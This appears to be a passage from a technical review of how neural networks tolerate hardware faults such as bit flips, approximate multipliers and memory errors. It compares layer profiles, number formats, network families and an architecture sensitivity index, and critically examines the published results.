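The paper describes its thresholds as counts of fraction bits, but those for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 are one higher than the number of fraction bits available. Taken literally, these thresholds mean that the lowest exponent bit was also safe in these networks, although flipping it doubles or halves a value. The two networks have identical thresholds in all three formats, so a count of whole bits is too coarse to rank them.

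The harm from a permanent fault also depends on whether the bit is stuck at 0 or 1. An exponent bit stuck at 1 can make numbers enormous, while one stuck at 0 usually did little harm. The sign bit showed the opposite pattern in language models' attention scores, which are mostly negative or near zero. Forcing every score positive (stuck at 0) could raise perplexity more than 1,500-fold, but forcing every score negative (stuck at 1) raised it by less than 10%.

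Ko and colleagues also tested one bit position at a time in BF16 weights and activations. Errors in the sign and fraction bits had little effect up to a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, but errors in exponent bits caused collapses at rates as low as 10⁻¹². At that rate, each run averaged only 0.15 flipped bits, so a single flip was enough to cause a collapse.

### Two ways to store the sign

Flipping the sign bit is relatively mild in floating point but severe in ordinary integers, which use two's complement. In the table above, it turned 10 into −118. Sign-magnitude encoding stores the sign separately from the size, so the same flip gives −10.

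*Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance* (Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues, 2020) compared sign-magnitude and two's complement encoding on six networks, including LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each network, they found the highest bit error rate in the weights that raised classification error by less than 0.5% of its fault-free value. This rate was up to ten times higher with sign-magnitude than with two's complement. Sign-magnitude did almost as well as two's complement with a sign bit that never flips.

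Much of this gain comes from making the errors smaller. If all bits are equally likely to flip, the sign bit causes about three-quarters of the average squared error in two's complement. Sign-magnitude encoding removes nearly all of that error, because flipping the sign bit only negates the weight, and most weights are close to zero. The network should therefore tolerate roughly four times as many flips.

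Pyne and colleagues also trained the same VGG network 20 times, changing only the random seed. The error rate these copies could tolerate differed by a factor of up to 4 in two's complement and up to 2.6 in sign-magnitude. No score based only on a network's architecture can predict such differences. If a study compares two architectures using one trained copy of each, any difference it finds could come from the random seed alone.

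### How to profile the layers

A layer profile lists how much accuracy the network loses when each layer is corrupted alone. The procedure is simple:

1. Measure the accuracy without faults.
2. Corrupt one layer and keep all the others exact.
3. Run the test images and record the accuracy loss.
4. Repeat with new random faults and average the losses.
5. Restore the layer, do the same for every other layer, and rank them.

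With approximate multipliers in the chosen layer instead of faults, step 4 is unnecessary.

As with vulnerability factors, the ranking of layers depends on whether the engineer corrupts the same number or the same fraction of values in each layer.

Some studies reverse the procedure, corrupting the whole network and protecting one layer at a time. *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2023) did this for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and found that protecting the most sensitive layer regained over 10 points more accuracy than protecting the least sensitive. The two procedures can give different results. If faults in either of two layers are enough to ruin the network, corrupting each layer alone shows that both matter, but protecting only one of them regains no accuracy.

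### RAPID-DNN's profiles of five networks

Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *RAPID-DNN*, profiled five networks to divide each one between two accelerators. They converted values to 16-bit integers, selected each value in a layer with 1% probability, and flipped one bit in each selected value. They repeated this 50 times per layer, testing weights and activations separately.

The seven fault modes were flips in the four lowest bits, the high bits, the sign bit and random bits, plus "burst", "structured" and "targeted" faults. Each layer's score is its average accuracy loss over all seven modes. The table lists the layers the method marked as critical. SqueezeNet is a small network with 1.2 million weights.

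| Network | Fault-free accuracy | Most sensitive layers (average loss in points) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.1% | second convolution (57.85), first convolution (36.35) |
| SqueezeNet | 67.4% | first convolution (31.53), two layers of the module after it (24.05 and 19.01) |
| ResNet-18 | 85.2% | first convolution (39.25), one layer in each of the first two residual blocks (15.89 and 12.70) |
| VGG-16 | 87.9% | last classifier layer (18.25), second convolution (15.14) |
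| MobileNetV2 | 84.4% | one layer in each of blocks 2, 7 and 14 (20.37, 18.36 and 17.63) |

The sizes of these losses are less reliable than the broad pattern. The paper doesn't define the last three fault modes, which make up almost half of each score and may dominate it. When Debnath and colleagues flipped high bits in 10% of values across a divided AlexNet, it lost 36.5 points, much less than the 57.85 for its second convolution alone at 1%. The test set was also small and apparently easy. ResNet-18 usually classifies about 70% of ImageNet images correctly, but it classified 85.2% of these 512 correctly.

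In the tests on the divided networks, flips in the lowest four bits of 10% of values had no measurable effect. Average accuracy was 54.7% with flips in the high bits and 46.4% with flips in the sign bit. The lower accuracy with sign-bit flips fits Pyne and colleagues' explanation of why the sign matters so much in integers.

The profiles helped only modestly. Dividing the networks with reliability in mind raised average accuracy under random faults from 47.5% to 57.3%, but a version that treated all layers as equally sensitive reached 55.0%, so the measured profiles added 2.3 points. Most of that gain came from SqueezeNet and MobileNetV2, and AlexNet gained nothing.

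### Two common rules about layers

The most fragile layer varies between networks. A popular rule is that it is the first, which is reasonable because an early error passes through every later layer and can spread at each one. In *RAPID-DNN*, this was true of only two of the five networks, SqueezeNet and ResNet-18. In MobileNetV2, the three most sensitive layers were spread from near the start to near the end.

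Older results were already mixed. *Fault Injectors for TensorFlow* (2020) found that early layers tended to be more critical in VGG networks, but that the last layer was the most critical in another experiment. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) still repeats the rule that early layers are more critical in convolutional networks. In language models, however, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found that accuracy fell only when faults hit the last three or four blocks. The effect was small. In one model, multiple-choice accuracy was between 81.3% and 82.2% for faults in the first 29 blocks and about 80.3% for faults in the last three.

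Another rule is that fully connected layers are more vulnerable to faults than convolutional ones. Sarmadi and colleagues cite it from earlier work, and *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) supports it with an experiment in which every bit of every parameter was equally likely to flip. Fully connected layers often hold most of a network's weights, so the result may reflect their size more than the fragility of each weight.

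AlexNet is a counterexample. Its first fully connected layer has about 38 million weights, and its second convolution has only about 307,000. Corrupting 1% of the weights in each affects roughly 380,000 and 3,000 weights respectively, yet the convolution had the higher score. This is probably in part because the convolution uses each weight at 729 positions in the image, while a fully connected layer uses it once. VGG-16 fits the rule, but only because of its last layer, which produces the class scores directly, so no later layer can mask its errors.

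The rule works better in transformers that store each weight as a single bit. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026) flipped 10% of one type of weight at a time and found the largest accuracy loss in the first fully connected layer of each block. More than two-thirds of that layer's outputs are normally negative, and the activation function sets them to zero. Errors change which outputs are positive, so the activation function passes on the wrong ones.

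Neither rule is reliable enough to replace profiling the network. One network's profile also may not apply to another. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) corrupted one part at a time in a small digit classifier and in MobileNetV2, and found no consistent order of sensitivity.

### Why layer losses may not add up

When faults are so rare that each inference has at most one, engineers can calculate the network's average loss from a profile of single-fault losses. They multiply each layer's loss by the probability that the fault lands there and add the results. This doesn't work when several layers have errors at once, as with approximate multipliers or a high bit error rate.

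The sum can be too high because it counts a prediction twice when two layers both spoil it. AlexNet's two highest scores add up to 94.2 points, but the network could lose only 77.1. Even well below that limit, two layers that each spoil a random 30% of correct predictions would together spoil 51%, not 60%.

The sum of the effects of single faults can also be too low, because errors that are harmless alone can together raise a wrong class's score above the correct one's. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) warned that engineers can't simply add these effects, because the faults interact in unpredictable ways.

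In *Exploring Neural Networks Quantization via Layer-Wise Quantization Analysis*, Gluska and Grobman (2020) measured how well the losses from single layers add up, but for quantization errors rather than hardware faults. In ResNet-18, they reduced the weights in random sets of layers to 4 bits and left the others at 8. The sum of the single-layer losses closely matched the measured loss up to about 10 percentage points. In MobileNets, the sum was too low. They attribute this to layers with small filters, where rounding shifts the average output, so errors in neighbouring layers no longer cancel.

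Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on a language model in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*. They reduced the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits, first one at a time and then all together. The increases in the model's loss (its prediction error) for the single layers add up to 0.093, compared with 0.100 for all layers at once. The difference is only 7%, though Hu and colleagues take it as evidence that the layers depend on each other.

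Individual pairs of layers can deviate much more from the sum of their separate effects. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Deep Vision Models with Integer Quadratic Programming* (2023) gives an example of choosing two layers to quantize with the least damage. Layers 12 and 19 look best because their separate loss increases add up to only 0.255, against 0.394 for layers 22 and 23. But when each pair is quantized together, the loss rises by 0.273 for layers 12 and 19 and by only 0.254 for layers 22 and 23, so choosing by the profile gives the wrong pair.

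Adding up the effects of individual errors is likely to work less well for bit flips than for quantization. Gluska and Grobman's method assumes that errors are small, independent and zero on average. A flip in a high exponent bit causes an enormous error, and ReLU and max pooling let upward errors through more easily than downward ones. Approximate multipliers that always err in the same direction also break the assumption that errors average to zero.

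One remedy is to measure pairs of layers as well as single ones, as *Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2023) does. For the 52 layers of MobileNetV2, this would mean measuring 1,326 pairs. Spantidi, Zervakis and colleagues (2021), in *Positive/Negative Approximate Multipliers for DNN Accelerators*, use a method that needs less computation. They rank the layers with a one-layer profile, then approximate them cumulatively, starting with the most tolerant, and measure accuracy after each step until the accuracy loss reaches the limit. Each measurement therefore includes the combined effect of all the layers approximated so far, but the order still comes from the one-layer profile, so the method could miss a favourable pair such as layers 22 and 23.

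## Comparing LeNet, VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and newer models

Since the most fragile layers differ between networks, whole networks probably differ in tolerance too. The published figures for the main families don't show by how much, because each comes from a different kind of test. Reagen and colleagues' small LeNet still classified most images correctly at a bit error rate of 10⁻³, while most runs of Ko and colleagues' ResNet-50 failed at 10⁻⁷. This 10,000-fold difference isn't a direct comparison of the two designs, because ResNet-50 has far more weights, and in that test it used 16-bit floating point and chose among 1,000 classes instead of ten. The usual figure for VGG-16, 1.04%, is the share of single errors that reach the output. For EfficientNet-B0, the clearest result is a count of harmless bit positions, on which it tied with ResNet-50. Neither figure can be converted into an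 accuracy loss at a given error rate.

### How many flips each network receives

At the same bit error rate, a larger network has more flipped bits because it has more bits in total. The table shows this for 8-bit weights and an error rate of 10⁻⁷.

| Network | Weights | Bits | Expected flips | Runs without any flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 480,000 | 0.05 | 95% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 42 million | 4 | 1.4% |
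| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 205 million | 20 | almost none |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 1.1 billion | 110 | almost none |

In 95% of runs, no bits flip and LeNet-5 keeps its full accuracy, so its average accuracy loss stays small even if the flips in the other runs are serious.

The larger networks can rank in opposite orders depending on whether they are compared at equal error rates or with equal numbers of flips. Suppose one flip lowers accuracy by an average of 0.10 percentage points in EfficientNet-B0, 0.05 in ResNet-50 and 0.02 in VGG-16, and that these losses add up. With ten flips each, the networks lose 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 points, so EfficientNet-B0 looks the most fragile. At an equal error rate of 10⁻⁷, they lose about 0.4, 1.0 and 2.2 points, so EfficientNet-B0 looks the most tolerant.

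An engineer choosing a network for a particular memory chip needs to compare networks at equal bit-error rates, because the chip will corrupt more bits of a larger network. To test whether an architecture's structure makes it fragile, a researcher needs to compare networks with equal numbers of flipped bits. For faults in the arithmetic units, exposure depends on how long the network computes. EfficientNet-B0 performs about 0.4 billion multiply-accumulate operations per image, ResNet-50 about 4 billion and VGG-16 about 15 billion, so the networks' relative exposure to arithmetic faults differs from their relative exposure to memory faults.

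The same reversal appears when exposure is added to real measurements. Tonetto and colleagues tested ten networks on the same set of ImageNet images, using 8-bit integers and 500 faults per layer for each input. The table gives six of them, including ResNeXt32, a much larger relative of ResNet. The last column multiplies the share of critical faults under software injection by the number of weights, scaled so that MobileNetV2 equals 1. It estimates how the networks would compare if their weights were stored in memory with the same low error rate.

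| Network | Weights (millions) | Fault-free accuracy | Critical faults, software | Critical faults, hardware | Critical errors at equal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 | 71.6% | 2.67% | 1.00% | 1.0 |
| DeiT-T | 5.0 | 72.2% | 9.95% | 0.91% | 5.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 69.4% | 1.76% | 0.64% | 2.2 |
| DeiT-S | 22.0 | 80.1% | 9.02% | 0.85% | 21 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 80.2% | 0.97% | 0.34% | 2.7 |
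| ResNeXt32 | 88.8 | 82.5% | 0.60% | 0.11% | 5.7 |

Per fault, MobileNetV2 is the most fragile convolutional network in the table and ResNeXt32 is the most tolerant. But at an equal error rate, MobileNetV2 would have the fewest critical errors and ResNeXt32 almost six times as many. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a bit flip in a stored weight does as much harm as the average fault in the software test, which injected as many faults into small layers as into large ones.

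Unequal exposure to faults can also distort an experiment that seems well controlled. *From Arithmetic to Logic* varied only the width of a small fully connected network. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵ on handwritten digits, the version with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while the version with 64 remained robust. The paper attributes this to errors with a non-zero average, which build up faster in neurons with more inputs. But in its formulas that effect scales with the square of the error rate, so it should be very small at 10⁻⁵. A simpler explanation is that the wide network received about 260 bit flips and the narrow one about 16.

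The paper's test of sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, avoids this problem by comparing models of equal storage size. Networks with at least 90% of their weights removed still did better than dense ones, so the benefit of sparsity doesn't come only from having fewer bits that faults can hit.

### Dataset, number format, accuracy and margin

Dataset difficulty can affect fault tolerance as much as architecture does. LeNet's probability of a critical fault rose more than tenfold when researchers trained it on small colour photographs instead of digits. We therefore learn little about either architecture by comparing a LeNet on digits with a ResNet on ImageNet. A fair comparison requires training and testing every network on the same dataset and injecting faults while the networks process the same images.

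Number format is just as important. *MRFI* (2023), which introduced a fault-injection tool, flipped bits in the weights of VGG-16 in several formats. The 32-bit floating-point version tolerated fewer errors than the fixed-point ones, and a version whose number range was fitted to each layer did best. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) found a similar pattern on physical hardware, using electromagnetic pulses to corrupt a memory chip holding the weights of VGG-11 and three ResNets. Accuracy fell sharply with 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point weights, while 8-bit and 4-bit integer weights preserved it better, especially in the larger networks.

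A fair comparison therefore uses one format for all networks. Even then, the format may lower accuracy more in some networks than in others before any fault occurs. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024), changing from 32-bit floating point to a short fixed-point format lowered fault-free accuracy from 56.55% to 51.24% for AlexNet and from 69.76% to 66.87% for ResNet-18. Researchers should compare each network's accuracy under faults with its own fault-free accuracy in the same format. Otherwise, they would count AlexNet's 5.3-point rounding loss as damage from faults.

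Low fault-free accuracy can make a network look tolerant, because its accuracy has little room to fall. *Not All Errors Are Equal* gives an example from tests of three language models, in which one computation fault was injected while a model produced the first token (a word or word fragment) of its answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell by 4.24 points, from 83.71% to 79.47%. On XCOPA, which asks models to choose between two options in less common languages, it fell by 1.35 points, from 55.72% to 54.37%.

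But guessing would score about 50% on both tasks. The fault removed 13% of the models' advantage over guessing on BoolQ and 24% on XCOPA, which reverses the order. Dividing the drop in score by the advantage over guessing corrects for this, although the result is very noisy when that advantage is small. The paper advises against drawing conclusions from tasks on which the fault-free model does badly.

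Two networks with equal accuracy can differ in margin, the gap between the scores of the top two classes, and the network with smaller margins will change more predictions under the same error. To control for this, researchers can keep only the images that every network classifies correctly without faults, group them by margin, and compare the networks within each group. If the difference in fault tolerance disappears, it came from the margins and not from how errors spread through the architecture.

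Accuracy and size are hard to separate. Across the ten networks that Tonetto and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the number of weights and the share of critical faults in hardware simulation is −0.89, so a fault was usually less likely to be critical in a larger network. Spare capacity could explain this, but the larger networks were also mostly more accurate and may have had wider margins. Training several copies of each network would also help, because changing only the random seed changed the tolerable error rate of one VGG network by a factor of up to four.

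### Four networks on the same dataset

Boukli Hacene, Leduc-Primeau and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison with many of these controls in *Training Modern Deep Neural Networks for Memory-Fault Robustness*. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and applied the same fault model, based on 8-bit values, to each network's weights and activations.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Activations (millions) | Fault-free accuracy |
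|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet18 | 11.2 | 0.55 | 94.87% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.56 | 94.86% |
| SENet18 | 11.3 | 0.86 | 94.77% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 | 1.53 | 93.80% |

PreActResNet18 is a ResNet that applies normalization and the activation function before each convolution instead of after it. SENet18 adds gates that strengthen or weaken whole channels. Some of the four networks were more robust than others, and the team concluded that the number of weights alone didn't explain the differences. Three of the networks have almost the same number of weights, so that number could not explain any difference among them. Counting only weights is also a poor measure of exposure to faults. MobileNetV2 has a fifth as many weights as ResNet-18 but nearly three times as many activations, and both weights and activations were subject to faults.

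These faults were unusually mild because the team assumed that the hardware detects each faulty bit and replaces it in a way that moves the value towards zero. With ordinary training, PreActResNet18 still reached 94.76% accuracy when one bit in a thousand was faulty, a loss of only 0.11 points with roughly 90,000 faulty bits in its weights. Networks may rank differently under bit flips that can make a value enormous.

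Boukli Hacene and colleagues also asked whether a large network on faulty memory is better than a smaller one on reliable memory. Halving the channels in PreActResNet18 removes about three-quarters of its weights, yet the smaller network reached 93.45% accuracy without faults. If an application can accept that accuracy, shrinking the network may save more energy than lowering the memory's voltage and tolerating the errors. They therefore compared energy use at equal final accuracy and found that, with ordinary training, faulty memory reduced the energy for memory access by a factor of up to 1.5.

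### The worst case: a few flipped sign bits

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, measured how much accuracy 48 ImageNet networks lose when an attacker flips one to ten sign bits chosen to do harm. They report the reduction as a share of the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 20% is a reduction of 75%. The table shows the range of these reductions within each family, averaged over one to ten flips, for two ways of choosing the bits.

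| Family | Networks | First selection | Second selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 4 | 67.4–91.6% | 67.4–91.6% |
| ResNet | 5 | 19.7–58.1% | 20.2–99.8% |
| EfficientNet (B0 to B5) | 6 | 7.8–82.4% | 37.9–89.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 4 | 15.5–53.2% | 23.3–79.9% |
| Vision transformers | 5 | 75.2–99.7% | 75.2–99.7% |

ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional family that uses design ideas from transformers. The VGG networks and vision transformers did badly throughout, but the other families' results overlap so much that knowing a network's family helps little in predicting how well it will do.

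EfficientNet has the widest range of accuracy loss under the first selection. B3 lost 99.7% of its accuracy after four flips, while B5 had lost 22.2% after ten. Averaged over one to ten flips, the loss was 82.4% for B3 and 7.8% for B5. Under the second selection, the two were almost equal, at 54.6% and 51.2%. The rank correlation between the two selections for B0 to B5 works out at 0.09, so the order within the family depends largely on which bits the attacker flips.

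The table leaves out B6 and B7 because their results for the first selection rise in suspiciously round steps, such as 30.0%, 45.0%, 55.0% and 70.0%. The average for ResNet-50 under the first selection is also inconsistent, given as 31.8% in one place and 52.7% in another. B1 has a fault-free accuracy of 77.43% in one set of results and 80.39% in the other, which suggests that the two sets came from different trained copies. Small differences between networks in these data therefore mean little, but many networks clearly collapse after a few flips.

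Random sign flips were far less harmful. In many of the 48 networks, even 100,000 flips didn't consistently reduce accuracy, but 16 networks lost at least half their accuracy. The share of weights flipped also matters, because 100,000 flips would hit about 3% of the weights in MobileNetV2 but less than 0.1% of those in VGG-16. Galil and colleagues found no clear relationship between a network's size and its vulnerability to the chosen flips. A score meant to predict average loss under random faults should not be expected to rank networks by worst-case loss, or vice versa.

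### What might make EfficientNet different

Unlike VGG and the standard ResNets, EfficientNet uses depthwise convolutions, squeeze-and-excitation gates and the swish activation function. All versions from B0 to B7 have these features, so they can't by themselves explain the gap between B3 and B5. Differences in depth, width and training are more likely causes. B5 had a higher fault-free accuracy (85.89%) than the larger B6 and B7, which suggests that it was trained differently.

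Most measurements that bear on these features are indirect, and neither of the two below isolates the effect of a single feature. MobileNetV2, which also relies on depthwise convolutions, had the highest share of critical faults in the hardware simulation. *The Weight of a Bit* also cites an earlier experiment in which electromagnetic pulses corrupted 8-bit weights of MobileNet, ResNet and EfficientNet models as a chip loaded them. Lightweight models lost up to 40% of their accuracy, and larger ones did better, supposedly because they have more redundancy. But if a pulse corrupts about the same number of bits in any model, it corrupts a larger share of a small model's bits.

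The effect of depthwise convolutions is conjecture. A depthwise 3×3 filter adds up nine products, while an ordinary 3×3 filter over 64 channels adds up 576. One corrupted weight is therefore a larger part of the sum, which could make depthwise layers fragile. But fewer errors accumulate in these layers when an approximate multiplier's errors all have the same sign. Random bit flips would also rarely hit the depthwise layers in EfficientNet-B0, because they hold only about 180,000 of its 5.3 million weights.

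A squeeze-and-excitation gate averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through two small layers, and multiplies each channel by a resulting factor between 0 and 1. This could limit some errors, because an error of 10 at one position in a 14×14 channel shifts the average by only about 0.05, and no error can push a factor above 1. It could also spread errors, because a wrong factor changes a whole channel, and a very large value in one channel can disturb the factors for all of them.

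The swish function multiplies its input by a sigmoid:

swish(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

For large positive inputs, swish returns almost exactly x, so it should let large upward errors through just as ReLU does. If an error changes a negative input from −1 to −1.5, ReLU still outputs 0, while swish's output changes slightly, from −0.269 to −0.274. Swish also rarely outputs exactly zero, which may matter more, because a corrupted weight does no harm when it multiplies an activation of zero. *From Arithmetic to Logic* found that networks with ReLU failed earlier than those with sigmoid, tanh or step functions, but it did not test swish.

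A direct test would change one feature at a time, retrain several copies, and inject the same faults into each version. ResNet-18 and SENet18 are a suitable pair for testing the gates. The 2019 comparison included both, but its faults always moved values towards zero, so it could not show how gates respond to very large values.

### Vision transformers and language models

Among the networks that Tonetto and colleagues tested, the vision transformer DeiT-S and the convolutional ResNet-50 are unusually well matched. They have similar numbers of weights and almost the same accuracy, and both used 8-bit integers and the same images. A fault was critical about nine times as often in DeiT-S as in ResNet-50 under software injection, but only 2.5 times as often in the hardware simulation. The comparison is imperfect because the faults hit convolutions in ResNet-50 and mainly attention calculations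 in DeiT-S.

The largest fault-injection study of language models is *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025), with more than 13 million injected faults. Each inference received one fault, either one or two flipped bits in a computed value to represent a computation fault, or two flipped bits in a weight to represent a memory fault that error-correcting codes can't repair. Performance fell by an average of 2.28% relative to the fault-free model. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on school mathematics problems.

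Faults reduced performance more on tasks that require the model to write an answer (3.2% on average) than on multiple-choice tasks (1.65%). In a multiple-choice task, a fault can change the scores without changing which option scores highest. When a model writes out a calculation, one wrong symbol can cause errors in every later step. In one example, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign halfway through a solution, and the final answer was wrong.

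Memory faults did more damage than computation faults in this study, because a corrupted weight affects every token the model processes, while a computation fault affects only one step. *Not All Errors Are Equal* controlled when the fault occurred and found that the more harmful type depended on the task, even for the same models. During the first token of the answer, a computation fault lowered accuracy on BoolQ by 4.2 points and a memory fault by only 0.6, because that token contains the whole answer. On a programming task, the memory fault did more harm, at 5.0 points against 4.0 for the computation fault.

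Sun and colleagues injected exactly one fault into each version of Qwen2.5 they compared, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and concluded that size doesn't affect resilience. This result applies only per fault. At an equal bit error rate, the largest model would have about 21 times as many flipped bits as the smallest. They also say that larger models become increasingly vulnerable to memory faults. The greater number of flips could make this true, but the experiment doesn't show it.

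Other design choices had clearer effects. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit and 8-bit weights kept nearly all their performance after memory faults, while the 16-bit floating-point version lost more. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks (experts), was slightly more vulnerable than a comparable ordinary model on multiple-choice tasks but more tolerant when writing text. A corrupted expert can disturb all the question's tokens at once, but the model may not use that expert again while writing the answer.

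### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. The same hardware error can do more harm at some steps than at others, so the step is another variable in the comparison. Schweitzer, Weiser and Gabbay (2026) tested this in *Iteration-Dependent Temporal Resilience in Diffusion Models for Approximate Computing*, using an 8-bit model that takes 100 steps to generate images like those in CIFAR-10.

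They replaced exact multiplication with a circuit that keeps only the highest one or two 1-bits of one operand. It treats 89 (64 + 16 + 8 + 1) as 64 if it keeps one bit or 80 if it keeps two, so it needs only shifts and additions. The circuit takes up over 30% less area and saves a similar share of power. They used it for 20 consecutive steps at a time and kept the other 80 exact.

Approximation in the first 20 steps made the images much noisier. From step 30 onwards, a window of 20 approximate steps had a negligible effect on image quality, but the effects added up over longer periods. When half of all steps were approximate and the last ten were exact, the images were still reasonable but noticeably worse. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and it tested approximate arithmetic, so hardware faults could produce a different pattern.

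### Networks made of lookup tables

The most tolerant networks in recent comparisons use small lookup tables instead of multiplication. *From Arithmetic to Logic* tested networks of these tables, each of which takes a few binary inputs and returns one stored bit. A table with six inputs has 64 entries, so one flipped entry changes the output for only one of the 64 input patterns. By contrast, a flipped weight in an ordinary neuron affects every input for which the corresponding activation isn't zero. The final layer of a lookup-table network counts the votes for each class, so a few wrong votes often don't change the predicted class.

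These networks lost about 2% of their accuracy with 10% of their stored bits flipped, and about 8% with 20% flipped. Conventional floating-point convolutional networks were already down to chance accuracy with 1% flipped, and a binary network reached that point at a slightly higher rate. Differences in exposure are unlikely to explain such a large gap, because the rates are shares of each network's bits and the tables can't produce enormous values.

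The tests covered small tasks such as recognising digits, clothing and spoken keywords, and the networks differed in much more than their arithmetic. The conventional networks were sometimes slightly more accurate without faults. Nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace a large convolutional network or transformer, so this advantage is not available for models the size of ResNet-50.

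## Computing a tolerance score from the network alone

Comparing networks fairly takes many trained copies and millions of injected faults, so engineers would like to calculate a tolerance score that predicts accuracy loss without measuring it in full. Some scores need only the network, not information about the chip. The one that needs the least computation uses only the network's structure, so it works even before training. Others use derivatives of the trained network's loss. The scores that need the most computation are found by searching for the largest error each neuron can tolerate before the predicted class changes.

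The structural score ranks whole networks, while scores from derivatives mostly rank weights and bits within one network. The searches rank neurons and layers, and averaging over the layers gives a score for the whole network.

### Relevance-based neuron scores

The structural score grew out of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining a network's decisions. The method gives the correct class a relevance of 1 and every other class 0, then works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs according to how much each one contributed. In the simplest version, if a neuron has a relevance of 0.2 and its inputs contributed 6, 3 and 1 to its total, they receive 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. These amounts add up to 0.2, so the total relevance in every layer stays at 1.

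*Accurate Neuron Resilience Prediction for a Flexible Reliability Management* (Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid, 2018) uses relevance to predict which neurons tolerate errors. Neurons with high average relevance over many training images should be sensitive to errors. The paper tests the predictions on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks by protecting neurons according to their scores and simulating hardware faults, and it reports a significant improvement over earlier methods. Computing the score requires a trained network and sample images, but no fault injection.

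Similar methods can pick out individual weights. In experiments on AlexNet and VGG-16, *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) found that bit flips did more damage in weights chosen by an explanation method than in the weights with the largest values.

### The architecture sensitivity index

Schorn, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks*, turned this idea into a score that needs neither training nor data. If the total relevance in each layer is 1, a neuron in a layer with n outputs has an average relevance of 1/n. Layers with few neurons should therefore be more sensitive to errors than layers with many. The architecture sensitivity index adds up this quantity over the layers, with two corrections:

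index = Σ (pooling factor × addition factor) / n

A lower index predicts a more tolerant network. The pooling factor is 4 if the next layer has 2×2 max pooling and 1 if it doesn't, because max pooling discards three of every four values but tends to keep one that an error has made too large. The addition factor is 2 if the layer's output goes into an addition, as with a residual connection, and 1 otherwise, because if 1% of the values in each of two inputs are wrong, nearly 2% of their sums will be. The addition also counts as a layer. If a layer has its own pooling, n is the number of outputs after pooling.

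Conservation of relevance justifies only the 1/n. The pooling factor is based on an observation and a plausible explanation, and the derivation doesn't show that the terms for different layers should be added together.

The table shows the index calculation for two invented networks that classify 32×32 images. Network A has three convolutional layers with 16, 32 and 32 filters, and pools in the second and third. Network B has three convolutional layers with 16 filters each, pools in the first and third, and adds the first layer's output to the second's.

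| Layer | Outputs (n) | Pooling factor | Addition factor | Term (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first convolution | 16,384 | 4 | 1 | 0.24 |
| A, second convolution | 8,192 | 4 | 1 | 0.49 |
| A, third convolution | 2,048 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| **A, index** | | | | **1.22** |
| B, first convolution | 4,096 | 1 | 2 | 0.49 |
| B, second convolution | 4,096 | 1 | 2 | 0.49 |
| B, addition | 4,096 | 4 | 1 | 0.98 |
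| B, third convolution | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| **B, index** | | | | **2.93** |

Network B has the higher index, so it should be the more fragile of the two.

The table leaves out the output layer. The published formula covers all layers, but the values Schorn and colleagues published must exclude the output layer too. It would add 1/10, or 100×10⁻³, to the index of a ten-class network, yet the highest index they list for such a network is 8.9×10⁻³. In a 43-class network it would add 23×10⁻³, and the highest value they list is 8.1×10⁻³. Including the output layer wouldn't change the ranking of networks for the same task, because it would add the same amount to each. But A and B would look almost identical, at 101.2×10⁻³ and 102.9×10⁻³.

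EfficientNet would cause the same problem, but worse. The formula has no rule for its squeeze-and-excitation gates, which contain very small layers, with as few as four outputs in B0. If that four-output layer were counted like any other, it would add 1/4 and outweigh all the convolutions.

### How well the index predicted changed predictions

To test the index, Schorn and colleagues ran automated searches for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. A low index was one of the goals of each search. From each search they took the 50 networks with the lowest validation error, retrained them from scratch and converted them to 8-bit values. They then flipped bits in the outputs of all convolutional layers at a bit error rate of 0.003, with 200 random fault patterns per network, and counted how many predictions changed.

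The linear correlation between the index and the share of changed predictions was 0.741 on CIFAR-10 and 0.898 on GTSRB, so the index accounts for about 55% of the variation on CIFAR-10 and 81% on GTSRB. That is impressive for a score that takes almost no computation. However, all the networks came from the same set of building blocks, and their indices varied widely, at least 26-fold on CIFAR-10 and 74-fold on GTSRB. The correlation could be much weaker among networks with similar indices, or between families as different as VGG and EfficientNet.

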